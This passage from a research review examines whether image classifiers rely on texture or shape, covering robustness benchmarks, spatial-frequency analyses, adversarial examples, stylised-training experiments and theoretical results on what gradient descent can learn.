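| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | about equal | 45% | 81% |
| Glitched | shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | about equal | 70% | 97% |
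| Vertical lines | redraws the image in bent vertical lines | about equal | 51% | 94% |
| Stickers | pastes patches of other images on top | model | 25% | 67% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with overlapping shapes | model | 64% | 90% |
| Luminance checkerboard | alters the brightness of alternate squares | model | 88% | 98% |

People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines, and older networks such as ResNets were far behind on the first three distortions. Still, the overall result is very different from 2018, when people did better on nearly every distortion. The gains from further training show that most of the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified.

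It is hard to be sure that the distortions were new to the models, but Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence. LAION-C was harder for the models than ImageNet-C, and its images were further from a large web collection on a measure of distance between image collections (about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C). The comparison with people also uses the best of 58 models for each distortion, so it does not show that any single model matches people on all of them.

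High accuracy did not make the models' errors similar to people's. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 1 if two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. Between people and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. They think the best models combine many cues, probably including the background. If so, a model could do very well on LAION-C without using global shape the way people do.

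### Spatial frequency

Researchers can describe the effects of noise and blur more exactly by treating an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, and its spatial frequency is the number of times the stripes repeat across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest possible stripes alternate from pixel to pixel and have a frequency of 112 cycles per image. A gradual change from a dark left side to a light right side has a frequency of about half a cycle per image.

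The Fourier transform breaks an image into waves of different frequencies and calculates how much of each the image contains. Blurring removes high frequencies and leaves broad patches of light and dark. A high-pass filter removes low frequencies and leaves fine lines and detail.

The distinction between high and low frequencies is different from the one between texture and shape. Leopard rosettes are a texture, but if they are 20 pixels apart they repeat only about 11 times across the image, which is a fairly low frequency. A sharp outline contains high frequencies as well as low ones, because an abrupt change from dark to light requires fine waves.

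### Training on filtered images

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. With only the lowest frequencies left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was above 30 per cent. Accuracy was about 50 per cent on photographs with only very high frequencies left, in which people could see almost nothing. Patterns that people barely see can therefore predict the label, although a network trained on ordinary photographs does not necessarily use them as much.

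The researchers measured which frequencies affect a network by adding one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same total strength, and recording the error rate. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

This may explain an odd pattern in the results on common corruptions. Random noise has more high-frequency content than natural images, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. The table shows accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities for each corruption. AutoAugment is a training method that applies a variety of changes to images.

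| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average frequency content as fog and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the densest real fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. Fog and this "fog noise" contain the same amount of each wave on average but combine the waves differently, and training on the noise evidently did not teach the network to ignore fog.

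### The band of frequencies that people and networks use

Vision scientists can also find out which frequencies an observer uses by adding noise limited to a narrow frequency band and increasing it until recognition fails. If a little noise in a band prevents recognition, the observer depends on that band or at least cannot ignore it. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 14 people and 76 networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

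They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20 per cent, and added noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest). For each band they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The width of the curve shows how broad a range of noise frequencies disturbs the observer.

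For people, the frequency band was one octave wide, the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. For networks, the width ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. One octave is a doubling of frequency, so 2.3 octaves is a factor of about 5 and 6 octaves is a factor of 64. Some noise that doesn't affect people therefore makes the networks less accurate.

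The human band is typically around 28 to 56 cycles per image, or waves four to eight pixels long in a 224-pixel image. People therefore seem to rely on fairly fine detail, even though they mostly choose the shape in cue-conflict images.

Networks with a narrower band tended to have a higher shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, position and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51 per cent. These are correlations, and Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether narrowing the band would change how a network behaves. Adversarial training is hard to reconcile with a simple causal account, because it widened the band, yet Kim and colleagues measured a much higher shape bias in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one.

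The wider band also seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies. The two groups used different networks, images and kinds of noise, so they may not have measured the same thing. According to the abstract of *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023), the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture, so it would be unwise to assume that all convolutional networks share one frequency preference.

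### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The usual method calculates how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the error.

A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in a colour image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, can change the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9 if every change has the right sign. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is only about 0.015. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial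 changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* also reports this combination from earlier work.

Adversarial changes can be of low frequency as well as high, so a filter that removes fine texture does not always remove them. Yin and colleagues found that the changes that fooled ordinary networks contained more high frequencies than natural images do, while those needed to fool adversarially trained networks were mostly of low frequency. Even ordinary networks were sensitive to nearly all frequencies, so an attacker could also search among the lower ones. This helps explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence.

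### Features that predict the label but that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that are highly predictive of the label in the data, rather than meaningless flaws in the network. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them.

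Their best-known experiment built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the result with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.

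The researchers then tested the new network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it got about 63 per cent right. It could hardly have learned this from the visible objects, which had no systematic connection with the randomly chosen labels. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

In a stricter version, the images in each class carried the label of the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would mislabel ordinary photographs. The trained network still labelled about 44 per cent of them correctly, more than four times chance.

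The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs may learn the same non-robust features. This is evidence about what networks learn from ordinary data sets, and it does not imply a limit on what the architecture can represent. It also does not show that the features are textures. Yin and colleagues think the features are probably related to the nearly invisible high frequencies that their networks could use to classify images, but a feature can be non-robust without being a repeating surface pattern.

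Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal Distill with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He constructed adversarial changes that fooled a network but did not contain such useful patterns, so a new network trained on the changed images learned almost nothing about ordinary images. His result is compatible with the original experiment, which shows only that some adversarial changes contain predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

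People may notice some of what the networks respond to in adversarial images without regarding it as a reason to call the object a cat. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people had to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images. The paper also suggests that limited visual acuity, or difficulty in taking in fine patterns spread over the whole image, may keep people from using such features.

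### Images that only the network still recognises

An attacker can also reverse the task and make a large, obvious change to an image without changing the network's correct answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did this mainly with the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10. At each step, a program adjusts the image to make a ResNet-18 more certain of the correct label. If the image is still too close to the original, the program moves it further away. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a distance of 16 corresponds to a typical change of 0.29 in each of the image's 3,072 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

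The ResNet-18 classified all the images in the table correctly, with almost complete confidence. VGG-11 is a second network that was not used to make the images. The last two rows show edge preservation and texture similarity, where 1 means no change.

| Distance from the original | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
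| VGG-11 | 97% | 80% | 64% | 49% |
| Edges preserved | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Texture similarity | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only five people took part, and each human figure is based on 12 to 19 answers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the overall decline is clear. At the largest distance, people chose "cannot tell" 83 per cent of the time. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, a ResNet-152's answers also stayed the same, while CLIP's accuracy fell to 33 per cent.

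Borji measured texture by comparing how often pairs of grey levels occur at a fixed distance from each other. By this measure, texture disappeared long before the edges did. A second measure, based on Gram matrices, stayed near 1 throughout, but Borji discards it because it is dominated by overall colour. The claim that the texture was destroyed therefore depends on which statistics count as texture.

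Borji tested whether a network that relies more on shape would recognise the images better, as might be expected if the edges survive better than the texture. The test used a small vision transformer, because earlier studies had found that transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. On images made for the convolutional networks, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than a second convolutional network did. Images made for the transformer also lost their texture before their edges, and other networks recognised them even less often.

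The transformer did not close the gap between people and networks, and Borji concludes that texture bias does not explain the gap. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the texture-bias explanation, but he did not report a shape bias for this transformer, which was small and trained from scratch. The ResNet-18 may have scored perfectly without recognising the objects by their remaining edges, because the program kept adjusting each image to suit that network. The program could therefore add any pattern that the network associates with the label, even one the network does not rely on in ordinary photographs.

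## Experiments that change the training or the architecture

Convolutional networks and transformers usually differ in training as well as architecture, so comparing a trained model of each kind cannot show which difference matters. An experiment can instead change either the training or the architecture and keep the other fixed. If changing the training images makes a network rely more on shape, its architecture can represent and learn that strategy. If networks with different architectures but the same training behave differently, the cause is the architecture or how well it suits that training.

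Most of these experiments measure shape bias with the disputed cue-conflict images.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues wanted a training set in which texture no longer predicts the label. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting, chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The method, called AdaIN, passes both pictures through a trained network and rescales the features of the photograph:

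F′ᵢ(p) = sᵢ · (Fᵢ(p) − μᵢ) / σᵢ + mᵢ.

Here Fᵢ(p) is the strength of feature i at position p, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the photograph, and mᵢ and sᵢ are the same quantities for the painting. A second network turns the rescaled features back into an image. Each feature is rescaled the same way at every position, so edges stay where they were while the feature's mean and standard deviation change to match the painting's. A lemur keeps its outline but may have brush strokes instead of fur. The cue-conflict images were made with a different style-transfer method, so a network is less likely to raise its shape bias just by adapting to the traces that one method leaves.

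Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The next table shows how often the correct label was among a network's top five predictions.

| | ResNet-50 | BagNet, 33-pixel patches | BagNet, 9-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on photographs | 92.9% | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | 16.4% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Trained and tested on stylised images | 79.0% | 48.9% | 10.0% |
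| Trained on stylised images, tested on photographs | 82.6% | 53.0% | 10.9% |

ResNet-50 did better on ordinary photographs than on stylised images, even when trained only on the stylised ones. What it learned from photographs helped little on stylised images. The BagNets did much worse, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the new data set forces a network to combine information over long distances. This is only partly true, because a BagNet that cannot relate parts more than 33 pixels apart still scored 48.9 per cent, which is high for 1,000 classes. Many small contours must therefore survive the stylisation, so a shape bias of 81 per cent may still include much local shape.

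The researchers also trained networks on a mix of the two kinds of image and used them for object detection, in which a system draws a box around each object. The detection scores come from two standard image collections, and higher scores are better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet, top answer correct | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 52.3 |
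| Stylised images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 55.2 |

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shape helps detection because bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the network trained only on stylised images was no better at detection than the standard one, so a strong preference for shape was not enough by itself to improve detection. The last network also had 60 extra passes through ImageNet, which may account for some of its small advantage in accuracy.

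The network trained on stylised images was more robust than the standard one to every distortion the researchers tried except blur, although it had not trained on any of them. The distortions included noise and low contrast. Training on both kinds of image reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these gains to the networks' greater reliance on shape, which stays fairly stable when noise or rain disturbs the texture.

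### Training when only one cue predicts the label

ImageNet photographs let a network use shape, texture or both. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which the two cues varied independently. In one set of runs the label was the shape, and in another it was the texture. They did this with the cue-conflict images, with corrupted photographs (where the type of corruption counted as the texture), and with Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones:

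```
S         S
S         S
S S S S S S
S         S
S         S
```

This figure has the shape label H and the texture label S. The set contained 3,250 such figures, at different positions and angles. They allow the fairest comparison because both tasks use the same 26 letters and a perfect score is possible on each. With the other images, nobody knows how much of each cue can be recovered.

Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and in less time. This is good evidence against the claim that convolutional networks inherently struggle to learn shape. It does not show which cue a network learns to use when shape and texture both predict the label, as in Kayyam's experiment, where small networks followed the texture.

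### Crops, colours, blur and noise

If the architecture doesn't prevent a preference for shape, something about ordinary training must reduce it. Hermann and colleagues suspected random cropping, a standard procedure that trains the network on a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, enlarged to full size. A crop that shows only a leopard's flank is still labelled "leopard", although most of the outline is missing. The researchers compared training on random crops with training on crops from the centre of the image.

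| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered the shape bias of all four networks but made them more accurate on ordinary photographs.

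Changing the appearance of the images, by contrast, raised shape bias. Random noise alone raised ResNet-50's score from 19.5 to 30.7 per cent, colour distortion to 25.8 and blur to 25.2, while rotating the images by right angles made no difference. The effects were cumulative, as the following table shows. Each row keeps the changes of the rows above it, and the sketches in the table are drawings of ImageNet's classes.

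| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
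| + changes to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The ratio rose because shape answers more than tripled, not only because texture answers fell. The last network gave more shape answers than texture answers, although it had not trained on any stylised images. It also lost 5.5 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy, nearly all of it after the first two changes.

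The results on sketches rose much less steadily. Colour distortion alone produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained, while the last three changes raised shape bias by 26 points but hardly affected the results on sketches. A higher score on cue-conflict images is therefore a poor predictor of how much better a network will recognise drawings.

### Training without labels

ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds with similar outlines, so the labels might push a network to rely on texture. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained the filters of ResNet-50 on tasks without class labels, froze the filters, and trained a classifier on top in the usual way. One task was to detect how far a photograph had been rotated. In another, SimCLR, the network had to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph.

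The choice of training task affected shape bias, but less than the choice of image alterations did. Shape bias was 21.9 per cent with ordinary labels, 32.3 per cent with the rotation task and 37.0 per cent with SimCLR. SimCLR's higher figure probably comes from its strong colour distortion and blur rather than from the absence of labels, because a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent. Most of the increase with the rotation task came from a fall in texture answers, as shape answers rose only from 13.5 to 14.2 per cent. A third task, which like SimCLR trained the network to produce similar features for altered copies of a photograph, lowered shape bias to 14.4 per cent.

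### Does shape bias make a network robust?

Training on stylised images increased both shape bias and robustness, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Stylising also makes the training images more varied, which might improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations with edge maps. These are white contours on black that preserve shape and remove texture without adding variety of style.

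The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on different versions of 20 ImageNet classes. Every network that began with altered images then trained on ordinary photographs, and all of them reached about 87 per cent accuracy on clean photographs. The researchers then measured accuracy on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and counted the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images. The shape-bias column is calculated from these counts.

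| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

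Training with edge maps more than quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. Training with the blended images produced the best accuracy and the smallest increase in shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles, as long as the images still look like photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

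One of their comparisons depends on how shape bias is measured. They treat the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, because it gave more shape answers and its performance fell more when they shuffled pieces of the image. The usual ratio reverses the order, because the edge-map network also gave more texture answers. The main conclusion holds under both measures, because it also follows from comparing edge maps with plain photographs, and the blended images with all the other altered ones. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50, where accuracy on corrupted images was 58.0 per cent after ordinary training, 52.2 per cent with edge maps and 78.2 per cent with stylised photographs. Further tests with two other architectures and with 200 classes gave similar results.

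Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for the same link across 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. None had trained on images from outside ImageNet. They ran every test on the same computer and prepared the images identically, because small differences in resizing or decompression can distort such comparisons. They computed rank correlations, which measure how closely the networks' order on one score matches their order on another.

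Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no significant outliers. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no clear relation to accuracy on corrupted images and a moderate positive relation to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50 per cent did best on the sketches and cartoons and under adversarial attack, and those with a higher or lower bias did worse.

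The results from the 48 networks are also evidence against a simple link between texture and fine detail. The network trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent but kept less of its accuracy on blurred photographs than the standard network. Networks with a slight ability to recognise images from their high frequencies alone tended to do better on most tests, except under adversarial attack.

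Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their results are correlations, which cannot rule out some causal effect of shape. They also measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images. Accuracy and preference for shape rose together on the newer images of Kim and colleagues, so the negative relation may be partly a product of the older test. The edge maps are still a counterexample to the claim that any method that raises shape bias also makes a network robust. Particular ways of using shape may still protect against particular corruptions.

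A more recent experiment fits that narrower claim. An event camera records changes in brightness, so it responds mainly to edges. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on photographs and also trained it to match the output of a network that had learned from event-camera recordings of the same images. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose towards the human level. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent, but accuracy on greyscale photographs rose from 62.4 to 64.6 per cent. The network was more robust than the standard one to heavy JPEG compression but less robust to severe pixelation, perhaps because pixelation breaks up the edges it relied on.

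*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a link between shape bias and robustness. The researchers penalised a network when its early features changed after blurring and, in a second version, encouraged images of the same class to have similar features. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 68.3 per cent to 68.6 per cent with the first version and 69.1 per cent with the second. They did not measure shape bias, so these small gains may have nothing to do with shape.

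### Changing the architecture

Hermann and colleagues also made the reverse intervention. They trained a ResNet-50 in which every convolution is replaced by attention, which weights each position's neighbours by their content as well as their location, and used the same training settings as for an ordinary ResNet-50. Shape bias was 20.2 per cent with attention and 23.2 per cent with convolution. Each attention layer covered only a 7×7 neighbourhood, so the experiment tests whether fixed filters cause the preference for texture, but not what happens when distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer.

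Other design changes had larger effects. With random crops, shape bias ranged from 11.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 28.2 per cent for AlexNet. Among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.66). Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent. The highest-scoring network had recurrent connections, but the design that best matched brain recordings scored only 20.3 per cent.

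A network's preference for texture may depend more on its final layers than on its filters. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the internal features of ordinary networks. Classifiers using the features just before ResNet-50's global average identified shape correctly in 66.2 per cent of cases and texture in 80.9 per cent, where guessing would give 6.25 per cent. Shape was harder to identify after the averaging. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to identify than texture, at 77.9 against 65.6 per cent, but it also became harder to identify in the layers that followed.

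Mummadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a network trained on photographs. They froze its convolutional filters and used stylised images to retrain only the normalisation layers, which stretch and shift each feature. The number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Training on photographs had therefore already produced features that can support shape answers, but they had little weight in the network's decisions.

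Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to make a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, rely more on shape without changing its filters. They spread out the nine positions that each max-pooling window covers, from a 3×3 block of neighbours to every second position in a 5×5 block, and trained only a new final classifier.

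| Images | Standard pooling | Spread-out pooling | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | −0.9 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | +0.5 |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | −1.6 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | +1.7 |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | −3.7 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | −12.8 |

Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards shape, which they say also caused the losses on dogs and textures. The evidence for this is thin, because accuracy rose on only two of the six collections and fell on sketches, which depend on shape more than almost any other images. The researchers also did not measure shape bias directly, for example with cue-conflict images. A standard ResNeXt-50 has just one max-pooling layer, directly after a first convolution with stride 2, so the change widens the receptive fields by only 2 × 2 = 4 pixels according to the standard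 formula. A simpler explanation is that the altered pooling disturbed the features that the frozen filters depend on, and that this did the most harm to fine distinctions between dogs.

### How much of the difference is due to convolution

For ResNet-50, replacing convolution with local attention changed shape bias by 3 points. Changes to the crops, colours, blur, noise and length of training changed it by 43 points, and training on stylised images changed it by 59. The original gap between ResNet-50 and people was 74 points (22 against 96 per cent). Stylised training closed about four fifths of that gap without removing the convolutions, so at least that much of the measured gap is not an unavoidable result of convolution.

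The numbers depend on which changes the researchers tried, so they are not shares of a total. The design of the whole network evidently matters more than the 3 points suggest. The numbers also depend on the cue-conflict images and their disputed human score. Still, the ranking is consistent with experiments on other images. In Burgert and colleagues' shuffling experiment, for example, the convolutional ConvNeXtV2 did about as well as a vision transformer.

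### Transformers, scale and language

Size may also explain the better results of recent models. Gavrikov and Keuper report that earlier studies, including one of a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, found that shape bias tended to rise with more training data. As a counterexample, they give a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs, which generalised better than the standard one but had the same shape bias of 21 per cent. More data of the same kind evidently does not always change shape bias. Larger models usually differ in the content of their data, the training task and the architecture as well as in the amount of data, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of size.

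*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests the use of shape without cue-conflict images. It asks whether a transformer's features separate an object from its background, and whether that separation depends on texture. The study covers 25 models, among them CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images, and others that learned from labels or from images alone. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe that estimates the probability that a patch with features f belongs to the object:

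P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b)).

Training adjusted only w and b, and the model's own weights stayed frozen. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs, then tested them on the same scenes with the object and the background filled with random textures or plain colours. In some versions a straight line divided the object into two different textures, so finding a uniform region was no longer enough.

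Many probes were almost as accurate on these images as on the photographs. Probes on untrained transformers did much worse even on the photographs, so the accuracy comes from training and not from the architecture alone. Most models trained on labels lost substantial accuracy when the textures changed, but DeiT III was an exception. The larger version of each design generally did better than the smaller one. Models trained to fill in missing parts of images tended to do best, so training with language is not the only way to get features that survive a change of texture.

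Further tests used abstract regions with no recognisable object. The probes tended to classify a region as the object if the other region surrounded it or if its border bulged outwards. They had no clear bias towards symmetrical regions, and their apparent bias towards parallel borders could have come from simpler rules about size and position.

The study included no convolutional networks, so it cannot show that transformers are better at separating an object from its background. That task is also easier than naming the object, and a model may contain the information needed for it without using that information to classify. On the visual anagrams, which require a model to name the object, a transformer trained with captions did far better than a similar one trained with labels. The two were also trained on different images, so the captions may not be the reason.

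## Studies of which features training picks up first

Training may never find weights that compute a given rule, even if such weights exist. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights based on the gradient, or how fast the error changes with each weight. Progress stalls if the gradient contains little information about the right rule. It can also stall if an easier rule has already removed most of the error.

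### A task with almost no information in the gradient

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to determine whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of positions in a d-bit string is odd or even. They chose the subset at random from the 2ᵈ possibilities and kept it fixed during training. The network had one hidden layer of 10d rectifier units, more than enough to compute the answer for any subset. Learning slowed as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

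To see why, let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label (1 or −1) and g(x) the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. If the error is ½(p − h)², its gradient for that weight is

E[p(x) · g(x)] − E[h(x) · g(x)],

where E stands for the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly g correlates with the target parity. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other, and g cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. In fact, the squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to E[g²], so the average square is E[g²]/2ᵈ. For d = 30 this is about a billionth of E[g²], which makes the term itself typically about 1/33,000 of the size of g. The gradient is therefore almost the same for every target. A larger network doesn't help, because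 the argument holds for any function g.

The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. A suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, which is a single fixed function. The examples also contain enough information to find the subset, since each one gives a linear equation, and ordinary algebra can solve for the subset once there are slightly more than d equations.

The theorem also concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, whereas ordinary training uses a few examples at a time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients for individual inputs, so the theorem doesn't prove that ordinary training must fail. Its authors believe that a carefully chosen starting network could learn random parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) repeats the caveat.

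Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also made a visual version of the task. Each example consisted of k small images, each showing a straight line, and the label depended on whether the number of lines sloping downwards was odd or even. A convolutional network scored each image and a second network combined the scores. The networks learned much faster when they were also trained on the correct slope of every line. With larger k, training on the final label alone made no progress. The slope of a line is an easy feature for a convolutional network, but training may not find it if the label depends only on whether the number of lines with that slope is odd or even.

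A parity is an extreme case, because knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the label. In an elephant's outline, the trunk alone is evidence for the label, so the theorem doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs rely more on texture than on shape. It is more relevant to drawings in which no single part predicts the answer. For example, it is consistent with the failure of the network that Villalobos and colleagues built to tell inside from outside by counting crossings, which relies on parity.

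### Why local patterns are easier for convolutional networks

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, proved that small filters can make a hard task easy. In their task, the label depends on only k adjacent bits out of n, such as ten neighbouring bits in a string of 1,024, and the network has to learn where these bits are and what rule applies to them.

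The convolutional network in the proof has one layer of filters of width k, followed by a linear classifier with a separate weight for each filter at each position. The filters start at random values, chosen so that each responds to only one of the 2ᵏ possible patterns. If there are enough filters, at least one responds to each pattern. The correct label is then a weighted sum of the responses at the right position, and gradient descent can find the weights. For k = 10, about 95,000 filters are enough to cover all the patterns with 99 per cent probability. The number of filters needed grows with 2ᵏ, so the network and the training time stay polynomial in n only if k is at most proportional to log n.

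A fully connected network's initial weights are drawn at random in the same way for every input position, so ten adjacent bits are as hard for it to find as any other ten. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,024. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that if the label is the parity of k adjacent bits out of n, with k proportional to log n, the gradient at the start of training is tiny unless the network's size grows faster than any polynomial in n. This part of the proof assumes uniformly random inputs and, like the parity theorem, uses the gradient averaged over all of them.

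The advantage comes from locality and does not require the network to use the same filters everywhere. A locally connected network, which learns different small filters for each position, can also learn these rules efficiently. In an experiment with rows of handwritten digits, where the label was the parity of the three middle digits, the locally connected network did better than the convolutional one. Both did well however long the row was, while a fully connected network did no better than chance when the row had 19 digits.

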